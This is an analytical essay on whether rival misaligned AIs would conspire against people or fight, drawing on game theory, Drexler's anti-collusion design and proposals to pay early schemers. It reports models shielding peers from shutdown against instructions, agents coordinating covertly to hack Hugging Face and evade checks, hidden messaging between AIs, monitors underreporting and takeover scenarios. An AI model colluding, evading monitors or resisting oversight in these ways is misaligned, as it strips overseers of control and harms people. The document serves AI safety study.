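AIs will probably get better at cooperating gradually, rather than jump from being unable to cooperate to cooperating perfectly. Today's AIs can't merge into a single agent, and the first ones to hold real power might coordinate only a little better than people do. AI coalitions would then gain power bit by bit, and people could notice the harm and pull back. Even copies of one AI might not unite automatically, because developers adapt models for different uses and each copy might want resources for itself.

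This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a conspiracy is certain from the start, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. People have carried out coups with ordinary human coordination, and AIs would only need to coordinate better than the people opposing them. Gradual change also helps only if people can see it, and conspirators would try to hide it. If the AIs become able to merge after people have handed them control, people will no longer be able to stop them.

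Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people can prevent AIs from colluding by setting them up in certain ways. In a 2019 report on AI services, he recommended having several different systems propose answers and varied critics look for faults, so that any one critic could expose a deception. Each system would see only the information it needed and would remember nothing afterwards. An AI that spends a few seconds checking a bridge design, without knowing who asked or what came before, would struggle to keep a plot going with other AIs.

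Having many AIs makes a plot against people harder to keep secret, but only if the systems decide independently. Suppose 20 AIs must all stay silent for a plot to remain secret, and each has a 0.9 probability of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the plot stays secret about 12 percent of the time. If the AIs are so similar that they all decide the same way, it stays secret 90 percent of the time. The similarity that would let AIs agree without talking would therefore also remove the protection people hoped to get from having many of them, so 20 copies of one model in different roles would add very little.

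People would also have to recognise a true warning among false ones, and developers would have to give up some convenience, since agents with memory and other agents to work with are more useful than agents with neither. Developers are currently moving towards more contact between agents. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) mentions laboratories that have experimented with swarms of dozens of agents, which coordinate on shared forums and review each other's work.

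Even if weaker AIs failed to conspire against people, somebody might soon build stronger ones that could. Drexler proposes using the weaker systems to help design and build defences while the defenders still control most of the world's resources. That seems sensible, but it means the division between AIs is a temporary advantage that people have to use quickly.

### Why people might have no seat at the table

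Even if A and B can agree, people could still offer one of them better terms or ask for a share themselves. Yudkowsky thinks people would fail because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who helped two AIs design a joint successor couldn't tell a design that would keep the bargain from one that would cheat them.

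If people did have that skill, they might not need to play AIs against each other at all, because they could use it to build one AI they trusted. Checking an AI's work may take less skill than building a trustworthy AI, since people can often check things they couldn't have made, such as a long proof. But here they would be checking the work of something far more intelligent that might be trying to fool them.

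People could also lose out simply because AIs can negotiate with each other much faster than people can. Suppose people offer A 10 units for its help against B, and their negotiators will return in a week. A and B talk to each other thousands of times before then. A mentions the offer to get a concession from B. B prepares for the plan, which makes helping people less valuable to A. B then offers A 20 units, which the two of them will take from people. When the negotiators return, A is no longer interested in their offer.

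Neither AI has to like or trust the other very much for this to happen. They have more chances to adjust the terms, and people aren't there to object. Human rivals often do the same, as when colonial powers, oligarchs or senior managers who hate each other unite against everyone below them. I think this version of the argument is more convincing because it needs only a faster channel of communication, not superhuman reasoning or access to anyone's code.

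At first, though, people would control much of that channel. People decide where AIs run and which other systems those AIs can contact, and two AIs at competing companies may have no private line. The AIs might get around this by hiding messages in ordinary text. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the book's online material, says that even models from separate training runs can already communicate in secret. People could ask a third AI to look for such messages, but the first one it found might persuade it to join the other AIs.

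Fast communication doesn't guarantee agreement either. In July 1914 European governments had ambassadors, telegraphs and several closely related monarchs, and they still went to war. Frequent contact gives A and B more chances to reach a deal, but they can also use it to threaten and deceive each other.

The same page compares people to a few children who are supposedly in charge of a city of sociopaths. At first the sociopaths are split into warring factions. This helps the children, who reward informers from a chest of treasure, but it only works until the sociopaths can take the chest. The situation is worse if the children want the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The ritual stands for getting misaligned AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, which would end the misaligned AIs' chance of ruling. Those AIs would search hardest for a way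 to unite when the superintelligence was nearly complete.

The comparison makes two large assumptions, that everyone in the city except the children is a sociopath and that the children never grow up. But it makes a fair point that a reward is useful only while people can still guard it. It also allows for a period in which the children's scheme works, and the children might use that time for something more useful than handing out treasure.

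### What current models do for each other

Experiments on current models can show whether one AI will side with another against the people giving it instructions. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight leading models tasks that, if carried out faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. The models were told how their past interactions with the other model had gone, but not to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it against their instructions, at rates as high as 99 percent. They protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected some they had identified as uncooperative.

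Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team didn't know the cause (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The models might have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or applying a general aversion to harm too widely. They might also really have wanted to preserve other AIs.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent study, repeated the tests with five of the models and found the same tendency. It then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, the protection given to humans and AIs didn't differ significantly, which is evidence against the idea that the models were siding with their own kind. Within one model family, Qwen3.5, larger models tended to protect their peers less, although the decline was uneven.

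For rival AIs to conspire, one developer's models would have to give such help to another's. Cassel and colleagues compared model families directly, but they studied milder kinds of help, such as comforting another agent or giving up computing time for it. Models did help other families, though Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped their own more, while Grok 4.3 helped its own less. Averaged across the settings, the differences reached 13 percentage points. Cassel and colleagues add that nobody has established a link between such regard and collusion in current models.

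The researchers also saw models work against each other. When one agent refused to give up its place in a queue for computing time, the other occasionally tried to trick it. For example, a Gemini model pretended to be the system, told a Kimi model that the simulation was over and instructed it to cancel its jobs. The targets generally saw through such messages.

These loyalties may be fairly easy to redirect. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them share points over ten rounds. The agents favoured their own group because they had watched its members favour each other. When Chen showed them a history of equal sharing, the favouritism almost disappeared, and when they saw their own group favour the other group, they did too. The stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group. That might help two AIs from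 rival companies cooperate if they had dealt honestly with each other, but it could also help a person who had dealt honestly with either of them.

An AI can spare another from shutdown without conspiring with it. In the tests by Potter and colleagues, the two models weren't competing for anything, and the one that protected the other had made no bargain with it. To conspire, rival AIs would have to trade favours at people's expense despite their conflicting goals, and keep their word even when they could gain by breaking it. A reluctance to see another AI shut down might make this easier, but an AI could have that reluctance and still work against its rival, just as many people would gladly put a competitor out of business without wanting him dead.

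An incident in July 2026 came closer. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents it meant to keep apart, but they found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed them. According to *PROVE* (2026), agents that were supposed to be checked "worked together against the check". Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own test scores to try out techniques for the others.

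Those agents cooperated against the people in charge without being asked to. But they all belonged to one developer, and Cassel and colleagues suggest that they may have regarded the whole swarm as themselves. If so, they would count as one side, and the incident would be weak evidence about whether they would have cooperated with a competitor's agents that had different goals.

Even if two AIs never agree to cooperate, one that is assigned to monitor the other could still ruin the monitoring by protecting it. If the monitor reports only half of the problems it sees because it doesn't want the other AI shut down, people lose half their warnings. Competition over computers or money might be less vulnerable to this, because each AI would gain from the other's defeat.

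## When the weakest of three parties gains from a fight

If rival AIs neither make a deal nor unite against people, they may fight each other, leaving people as the weakest of three parties. In 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel described how someone in that position can benefit, using the Latin phrase *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices". Third-party gain is a benefit that a party outside a conflict gets from the conflict itself.

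Two rivals may hold each other in check, so that a third party can take something either of them would otherwise have kept from it. Or they may compete for the third party's favour, as merchants do for customers. Simmel noted that this advantage disappears once the rivals act as one, so it matters a great deal whether AIs would collude.

Simmel distinguished a third party that merely benefits from a quarrel from one that deliberately starts or prolongs it. People who wanted to set two AIs against each other would have to know each one's goals and mislead both without getting caught. If the AIs found out, they would have a shared reason to turn on people. Bystanders would avoid that risk, but they would have no say in when the fight started or how the AIs conducted it.

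### The three-person duel

In a standard example from game theory, a weak party gains from a fight between stronger ones. Alice, Bob and Charles fight with pistols until only one is left. Alice hits her target with probability 1/3, Bob with probability 2/3, and Charles never misses. They fire in turn, Alice first and Charles last, and anyone may miss on purpose. According to Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels*, Alice should fire her first shot into the air.

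If she hits Bob, Charles will shoot her next. If she hits Charles, Bob will have the first shot at her. But if she misses, Bob will aim at Charles, who is the greater danger to him, and Charles will aim at Bob if he gets the chance.

With probability 2/3 Bob hits Charles, and Alice has the first shot in a duel with Bob. She wins with that shot with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 they both miss and the duel starts over. Her chance of winning the duel, w, therefore satisfies w = 1/3 + (2/9)w, which gives w = 3/7. With probability 1/3 Bob misses Charles and Charles kills him. Alice then has a single shot at Charles, which hits with probability 1/3.

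Alice's chance of survival is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 percent. Bob's is 24/63 and Charles's is only 14/63, although he is a perfect shot. Alice's chance would have been about 31 percent if she had aimed her first shot at Charles, and about 26 percent if she had aimed it at Bob.

She does well because nobody shoots at her while both of the others are alive, and because she then has the first shot at whoever is left. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, studied a version with no fixed firing order, where each shooter is chosen at random. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, each player does best by aiming at the stronger opponent. The weakest then survives 36 percent of the time, the middle player 35 percent and the strongest 29 percent.

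Their figures also show what happens if the two stronger players shoot at the weakest first. The weakest player's chance of survival falls from 36 percent to less than 9, while the best shot's rises to 43 percent and the middle player's to 48 percent. Both stronger players would therefore gain from agreeing to get rid of the weakest, but each could do better still by breaking the agreement. If the middle player aimed at the best shot instead, its own chance would rise to 54 percent. Two AIs that had agreed to act against people first would face a similar temptation to turn on each other.

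The weakest player isn't always the most likely to win, even when the two stronger players shoot at each other. In the random-order version where one player never misses, Amengual and Toral find that this player is the favourite over a larger range of the other two's accuracies than either opponent is. The example with accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 is famous partly because those numbers favour Alice.

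### If the survivor is too strong to beat

Now suppose Alice hits only 1 percent of the time and nothing else changes. Bob and Charles still shoot at each other, and she still has the first shot at the survivor. Her chance in the duel with Bob is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 1/3), or about 1.5 percent, and her chance against Charles is 1 percent. Overall, she survives 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1, or about 1.3 percent of the time. Bob survives about 66 percent of the time and Charles 33 percent.

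The two stronger parties are as hostile to each other as before, but the weakest gains almost nothing from their hostility. In this game, a fight between the stronger two helps the weakest party only if that party can beat whoever is left.

The game assumes that the survivor is unhurt, but a real war would probably damage the winner. According to Amengual and Toral, a weaker shooter who fires first in a duel is the favourite if her accuracy is above a/(1 + a), where a is the stronger shooter's accuracy. Against a perfect shot, Alice would need to hit more than half the time. With an accuracy of 1 percent, she would be the favourite only against an opponent whose accuracy had fallen to about 1 percent.

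Even severe damage to the survivor might not restore Alice's odds. If the survivor lost nine tenths of its accuracy in the fight, Alice would live about 12 percent of the time. For her chances to return to 40 percent, the survivor's accuracy would have to fall to about 1.5 percent.

The more evenly matched two sides are, the more the winner loses. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each unit destroys enemy units at a steady rate. The larger side does more damage and loses a smaller share of its force, so its advantage grows as the fight goes on. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that a side's fighting strength in this model is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If 100 units fight 90 equally good ones, the larger side wins with about 44 units left, the square root of 100² − 90².

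Numbers matter less in hand-to-hand fighting, or when each side bombards an area at random. Strength is then proportional to numbers, so a side with 100 units that beats a side with 90 has only 10 left. The table shows how many units the winning side has left if it starts with 100.

| Loser's units at the start | Winner's units left, aimed fire | Winner's units left, hand-to-hand or random fire |
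|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87 | 50 |
| 90 | 44 | 10 |
| 98 | 20 | 2 |
| 99 | 14 | 1 |

Suppose people have 20 units, each as good as an AI's, and wait for the fight to end. Under aimed fire, they could beat the winner only if the loser had started with about 98 units or more. Under random fire, just over 80 would be enough. If a human unit were only a hundredth as effective as an AI's, people's 20 units could beat fewer than two AI units in an aimed fight. For people to win then, the AIs would have to start within about 0.02 percent of each other, and nobody could count on that.

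These models are useful for seeing which factors matter but bad at predicting particular battles. MacKay reports that attempts to fit them to campaigns such as Kursk and the Ardennes have been only partly successful. The models also assume that both sides wear each other down gradually, but an AI that disabled its rival with one successful intrusion might lose almost nothing. An AI that lost most of its running copies could start new ones from storage if it still had the computers, so it might be weak only briefly. People would do better if the war had destroyed computers and power stations, which take much longer to replace, but people need power stations too.

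### Deciding who wins

People might not have to beat the surviving AI system if they could decide which one survived. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of which two parties out of three would team up. He assumed that each party wants to control the others, that a stronger party can control a weaker one, and that a pair's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

Suppose three parties have strengths 4, 3 and 2. The middle party would rather join the weakest and be the senior partner than join the strongest and be the junior one. The strongest party would be senior in either pair, so it is happy with either partner. Caplow therefore expected the weakest party to end up in the winning pair, although his theory didn't predict which of the others it would join.

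Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, expressed this reasoning mathematically by measuring each party's power as its share of all the control in the group. If the middle party and the weakest join forces, the middle party controls both of the others and has a share of 2/3, while the weakest controls only the party left out and has a share of 1/3. The weakest also gets 1/3 if it joins the strongest. So it can expect to be on the winning side, but always under its partner's control. That may be tolerable for a small political party, but people who helped one misaligned AI defeat another might end up under the winner's lasting rule, which they were trying to avoid.

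The same reasoning applies to parliaments. If three parties have 49, 48 and 3 of the 100 seats, any two of them are needed for a majority, so the party with 3 seats has as much formal power as the party with 49. If the seats are split 55, 42 and 3, the largest party can pass anything alone, and the smallest can no longer affect the outcome of any vote, though it still has 3 seats. In Shenoy's terms, the largest party is now a dictator and the other two are dummies. Caplow predicted that no alliance would form in such a case, because the largest party would have no reason to join one and the other two couldn't beat it together.

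People may not be in the same position as the party with 3 seats in the first parliament, because votes all count equally but fighting units can differ in strength. Suppose A has 49 units, B has 48, and people have 3 and side with B. If all the units are equally good, B and people have 51 between them and win. If people's units are harmless, A can destroy B first, still have about 10 units left, and then deal with people.

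A formula in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) gives the answer for cases in between. It covers one side that chooses its targets well against an alliance of different forces. In this example, people tip the balance only if each of their units does at least about a third as much damage as one of B's. If B had 40 units instead of 48, people couldn't save it even with 3 units as good as B's, because 43 equally good units lose to 49.

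A small party can have more influence than its size suggests if it controls something both sides need, such as a power supply. But it would still have to worry about what happens after one side wins. A political party that helps form a government can usually bring it down later by changing its vote, but people who help B destroy A can't later threaten to switch to A.

### When every AI turns on the leader

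People wouldn't need to beat a survivor if the fighting never produced one. The sceptic whose table showed why allied AIs might betray each other also describes such a case, comparing it to crabs in a bucket that pull back whichever one is about to climb out.

Suppose an AI could defeat people and all other AIs in a single attack once it was ready. The other AIs would know this, so when one was nearly ready, stopping it would become their most urgent aim, and they would help people do it. Another AI would then take the lead, and the same thing would happen to it. In the meantime, the AIs wouldn't mind much if people attacked one of them. They would act against people mainly to prevent something that threatened them all, such as people shutting down the electricity grid.

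The theory of duels offers some support for this. Amengual and Toral point out that with more players, more guns point at the best shot, and in their simulations with four players the best shots tended to die first. The threat of being targeted may even prevent the fight. Flitney and Abbott note that if all three players are perfect shots and have unlimited rounds, nobody wants to kill first, because the killer would be the third player's next target. All three survive, though in that version no player is weaker than the others.

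Kress and colleagues reach a grimmer result for a war in which everyone fires continuously. If one side is stronger than all the others combined, it wins. Otherwise, the others direct more of their fire at any side that comes close to dominating, so no side wins and the continued fighting eventually destroys them all. This result assumes that each side wants both to survive and to see its enemies destroyed. When the researchers assumed instead that each side cares only about slowing its own losses from moment to moment, the weakest side regained its advantage.

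They had the Syrian civil war in mind, and speculated cautiously that its many parties were heading for mutual destruction unless an outside power such as Russia made one of them dominant. In December 2024, rebels led by a group that grew out of one of those parties overthrew the government within two weeks. The model leaves out the possibility that an army collapses or stops fighting long before the enemy destroys it. A war between AIs could end just as abruptly if one side found a weakness in the other's software.

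The outcome for people depends heavily on whether the other AIs destroy each leader they pull down or only weaken it. If they destroy it, five AIs become one after four rounds, and people have to face the last one alone. If they only weaken it, the struggle can continue, but in any round they might fail to stop a leader's attempt to win. Even with a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt, they have only about a 35 percent chance of stopping ten in a row.

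The other AIs also have to notice the attempt in time and still be strong enough together to stop it. The leader will try to hide what it is doing. It might also offer some rivals a share of what it gains if they stand aside, and an AI that expects the leader to win anyway might accept. So the other AIs could protect people for a while by turning on the leader, particularly if the AIs are similar in strength and watch each other closely, but this protection seems unlikely to last indefinitely.

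### Four conditions, near human ability and far beyond it

Taken together, these models suggest that people would be most likely to gain from a war between AIs if the following were true:

- The AIs fear each other more than they fear people.
- The AIs are closely matched.
- People can tip the balance between them or finish off the survivor.
- People can stay out of the fighting.

AIs near human ability might well fear people more than they fear each other, because people would at first far outnumber each camp of AIs and own the computers it ran on. Bob ignores Alice because Charles is more dangerous, but people would be closer to Charles's position than to Alice's, and they would have the most to lose if every camp targeted them.

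AIs far superior to people would have much less to fear from them and more to fear from each other. That is better for people, but it doesn't make them safe. Even if people were no threat themselves, they might build another AI that was. An AI could disable people to prevent this, as Bob might take a moment to disarm Alice if he thought she was about to bring in a better shooter.

Close matches seem fairly plausible between AIs near human ability, since several companies could build similar systems within months of each other. They are less certain between AIs far above human ability, because if AIs can speed up their own development, a small early lead could become a large one before the fighting starts. The winner would then suffer little damage, and a little help from people wouldn't change the result. But if the leader's discoveries spread quickly or further improvements become hard to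 find, the AIs might stay closely matched even at a very high level.

If the AIs were near human ability, people would have a good chance of deciding which one won, and might also be able to defeat a damaged winner. Against far superior AIs, people would be more like Alice with an accuracy of 1 percent, unless they still controlled something both AIs needed. A party that can decide a war may still not survive it. *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017) finds starting strengths at which one side can't win whatever it does, but still determines which of the others wins by how it divides its fire.

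People are best placed to gain from a fight between AIs when the AIs are already strong enough to worry mainly about each other but still weak enough for people to affect the result. There may be no such period, because people could lose the ability to beat an AI damaged in the fight while it still saw them as the main threat.

People would find it hard to stay out of the fighting, whether the AIs were near human ability or far beyond it. Alice can fire into the air because the rules let her and because bullets hit only the person they are aimed at. AIs near human ability would run on computers in or near cities, depend on human technicians and probably use the same networks as hospitals and banks. Each side would have reason to recruit people or to stop them working for the other. If the AIs were far superior, people might have nothing either side wanted, but they would still live among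 the targets and could do little to make the AIs fight elsewhere.

The strong can also force a bystander to act. Suppose three duellists have accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the weakest fires last, and the game ends with nobody winning anything if all three hold their fire in a row. If the two stronger players hold their fire, the weakest must shoot at someone or get nothing. In one equilibrium, the weakest survives only about 8 percent of the time and the player who never misses survives about 75 percent. In another, where the two stronger players shoot at each other as usual, the weakest survives about 81 percent of the time. Two AIs could similarly refuse to move against each other until people had committed to one side.

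People can't stay out of the fight and also influence who wins. If they wait, they avoid becoming a target, but they have to be able to deal with whichever AI wins. If they join early, they can affect the outcome while both AIs still need help, but the AI they oppose then has a reason to attack them. Waiting works for Alice because she hits a third of the time. If she hit only 1 percent of the time, she might do better to offer Bob her help while Charles is still alive, provided that she had useful help to offer and some reason to think Bob would spare her afterwards.

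## What people could offer rival AIs, and whether a deal would hold

Offering to help Bob benefits Alice only if he wants her help and has a reason to keep the bargain once Charles is dead. People hoping to play one AI against another would need the same two things. The first is leverage, meaning something they can give or withhold that changes how a stronger party behaves.

Controlling something that an AI needs doesn't always give people bargaining power. Suppose an AI needs electricity and any of 100 companies could supply it. If 99 refuse and one agrees, the AI still gets its electricity. Even if two rival AIs bid against each other for people's help, people might undercut one another to provide it.

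### What an early AI would need from people

Electricity is the most urgent need. A data centre that loses grid power can run on backup generators, but it often has fuel for only a day or two. People run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, as the research group AI Impacts points out.

An AI could last much longer without new chips. Its existing computers might work for years, and it could run more copies of itself on them by making its software more efficient. Without chip factories, though, it would eventually stop growing. That might not matter to an AI with no competitors, but it could be fatal if a rival was still getting chips, so the rivalry could give people leverage.

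People also decide what AIs may legally do. An AI can't own a bank account, sign an enforceable contract or sue anyone. It could get around this by working through a person or a company, if it trusted them. Its developer can restrict what it has access to, or switch it off. An AI that copied itself to outside machines would escape that control, but it would have to pay for computing power or steal it, and stay hidden. People would lose both kinds of leverage if they could no longer enforce their decisions, for example because an AI could defend its own data centres.

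Power plants and chip factories depend on physical labour, so people would lose much of their leverage once robots could do that work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Under this test, AIs are self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. Their robots would have to mine quartz, make chips, maintain power stations and repair one another. She thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

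Cotra and Lee debated this forecast later in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, put the chance of AI self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10 percent, with a median estimate of 50 years. Robot hands are much less sensitive than human ones, and a robot that has to return to the factory every week for a new elbow motor isn't worth having. Chip factories also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.

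Cotra replied that robots are held back more by a lack of intelligence than by poor bodies, and that companies have strong financial reasons to train AIs on exactly the tasks that limit chip production. She also thought that very capable AIs might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves.

People could lose most of their leverage long before either date. Lee thought an AI might be able to direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it became fully self-sufficient. He expected this to take tens of millions of people. Cotra thought it might take only thousands, though Cotra guesses that tens of millions are needed today. Tens of millions of workers could stop an AI by refusing to work, but an AI that needed only 1,000 could probably recruit them from among billions of people with bribes or threats.

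### Paying an early AI to change sides

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes using this leverage early. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate with its developers while working against them. In the paper's example scenario, a schemer does nearly all the programming at an AI company in March 2028. It has little chance of seizing power, so it mostly does its job, but it secretly sabotages research that might expose it. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

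The company might have prevented this by paying the first AI to confess. The AI would also report security holes, reveal any secret signals between AIs and stop sabotaging safety research. The company would pay by donating to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

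Redwood Research describes an AI that has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future and expects a better model to replace it soon. That expectation might push the AI into a reckless takeover attempt, but it also gives the AI a reason to consider other offers.

An early AI's main alternative to a deal with people is to help its successor and hope to benefit. But the successor may want something else, especially if the developers have changed how they train it. It might reward the early AI out of gratitude, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists. Redwood Research compares this to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will pay for it. The early AI could also try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted even though they could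 work openly.

People could offer less in such deals if the AIs were divided. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* first considers united AIs with a 10 percent chance of taking over. People offer them half of all future resources. If there is an even chance that people will keep their promise, and the AIs halve the offer's value again because they can't be sure what is true, the offer is worth 12.5 percent of all future resources to them. They would accept, since that is more than their 10 percent chance of taking over, but people would have promised half of everything to prevent an attempt that would probably have failed.

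If 20 AIs that each want power only for themselves share the same 10 percent chance equally, each can expect 0.5 percent from a takeover. Even if they doubt people's promises just as much, an offer of slightly over 2 percent would win one of them over, and a single informer might be enough to stop the rest.

Finnveden still expects only a modest benefit overall. He roughly estimates that if an AI company promised 10 percent of its equity to AIs that cooperated, the total risk of takeover would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. The estimate includes futures in which deals are unnecessary or fail.

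How much people would have to offer also depends on the AIs' traits, and developers may have some influence over these even if they fail to align the AIs. An AI that values each additional computer less than the last might settle for a modest but certain share. One without spite would have no reason to use resources to hurt people or its rivals. Even a slight wish for people to get what they want could matter, because an AI that wanted the rest of the universe would lose almost nothing by leaving them the solar system. Developers could train several models in different ways, test them for such traits and deploy the best. But a model might fake its results, and traits that appear in ordinary tests might not last through a war.

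### Making trade pay better than war

People could also give AIs legal rights, so that they would have more to lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that AIs are the property of the companies that make them. If an AI shares 40 percent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the owner has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, so the AI has good reason to resist.

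*From Conflict to Coexistence* describes Salib and Goldstein's initial model, which has two players, humanity and a single AI. Each can attack or ignore the other. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure, with people's payoff listed first.

| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People ignore AI** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
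| **People attack** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both therefore attack and end up with 1, when they could have had 5.

Now suppose that peace lets them trade for ten years, and that each gains 1 a year from trade. Mutual peace is then worth 15 to each, while attacking a peaceful opponent still yields only 6. So if people will be peaceful, the AI does better to be peaceful too. War is still possible, because a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack. But peace would be the AI's better choice as long as it thought people had more than a 10 percent chance of remaining peaceful.

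To make such trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. They have in mind billions of small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug. They don't think people and AIs could just sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. A right not to be switched off would do less by itself, because it creates no new wealth and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines.

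Trade could continue even after AIs became better than people at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either for research worth 100 to it or to steer a robot that replaces a broken fan. If a person will replace the fan for 5, the AI should pay the person and do the research. But people might not earn enough to live on. If a specialised robot could do the job for 1, the AI would pay a person no more than that.

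In the model, the AI also has less reason to keep the peace as it grows stronger. If it could seize everything people own and replace them with robots, a successful attack might be worth 20 to it, compared with 15 from peace. Saklakov's model, in which people choose whether to trust an AI or strike first, has a similar result. Conflict is the only equilibrium once the AI expects to do at least as well from confrontation as from peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs could use their new wealth to gain power, but they expect the rights to do more good than harm where the rights have any effect.

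*From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that the initial model leaves out too many players. With several AIs, property rights might be more attractive, because each AI would want protection from the others. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this argument and proposes that AIs own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources they need to exist. People could then offer rival AIs the use of human courts.

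But a court needs a way to enforce its rulings. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that people won't be able to enforce any balance once AIs surpass them. The AIs might enforce property rights themselves, since each could fear being robbed next. However, they could protect one another's property without protecting people's.

### Whether either side could trust the other

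An AI has good reason to doubt an offer from its developer, which controls most of what it sees and often invents situations to test how it behaves. A generous offer in exchange for a confession looks like such a test. Redwood Research suggested in *Being honest with AIs* that companies choose a string of text and never lie to an AI when that text is present.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes how a company could make its statements to AI systems credible. The company would put important statements between special tags, remove those tags from users' messages and keep a record of each time it used them. It would also store the weights of every model it deployed, so that it could compensate the models later. An AI might still suspect that the policy was fake, though Forethought hopes that advanced models could recognise years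 of real public discussion about it. The policy would also require companies to give up some useful tests that depend on false offers.

Even if the offer is real, the AI might not get to keep the money. Alexa Pan, in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, imagines people putting it in a bank account and giving the AI the login details. Unless the AI spends the money immediately, it has reason to fear that someone will take it back, because the law doesn't treat the AI as a person. Pan therefore favours quick payments that people can't reverse. She also thinks that an AI doing AI research would have a good idea of which evidence was hard to fake. But developers can already implant some false beliefs by training models on invented documents, and she suggests stopping some of the research that would make developers better at this.

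People would have just as much trouble trusting the AI. They can check a security hole as soon as the AI reports it, but they may not be able to tell whether the AI is hiding another. Good safety research is harder to verify, and a promise not to take over is harder still. Payment could also encourage bad behaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that if people pay for evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme, save the evidence and sell it.

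*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, doubts that training would produce anything like the human sense of honour. Redwood Research's plan relies less on honour, because an AI that cheated could lose its payment when people investigated later. But delaying payment shifts risk from people to the AI, which has to believe that people will still be in control years later, will be able to tell that it was honest and will then pay. Paying at once would reduce the AI's risk, but people could no longer withhold payment if it cheated.

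There is a little evidence from an existing model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. According to Transformer, it accepted their deal more than 75 percent of the time, and they donated the promised $4,000 to causes it chose. But offering money had no more effect than offering to let it take its objection to Fish, who was responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. Objecting to a task is also much easier than giving up a plan for takeover, and it isn't clear whether a deal with one copy of a model would bind the others.

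### When a rival offers more

Suppose A is a weak AI that knows how to stop B, a stronger one. If A tried to take over on its own, it would have a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and people would delete it if it failed. People offer A 10 percent of all future resources if it exposes B. B offers A 20 percent if A keeps quiet. A thinks people and B are each 50 percent likely to keep their promise.

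| What A does | Chance that its side wins | Share A would get | Chance of payment | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts its own takeover | 1% | 100% | – | 1% |
| Exposes B | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Keeps quiet for B | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

People's offer is worth four times as much to A as an attempt that would almost certainly fail, but B's offer is worth even more. People could beat B's offer by promising more than 15 percent, or by convincing A that they were more than 75 percent likely to keep their promise. They could also improve their defences so that B was less likely to win even if A kept quiet.

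B could respond by raising its offer. Suppose either people or B must win, so people's chance is 40 percent if A keeps quiet. A's help then raises people's chance by 40 percentage points, to 80 percent, and its silence raises B's chance by the same amount. If people and B both value resources in proportion to their quantity, the most each could promise A and still gain from the deal is the same, and A will side with whichever it trusts more.

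People may be willing to offer more than B would because they need so little. Finnveden notes that a tiny fraction of the universe's resources could support a trillion people living good lives on Earth. But Redwood Research warns that very large offers may be less credible. Pan adds that nobody alive today has the authority to commit the resources of future generations.

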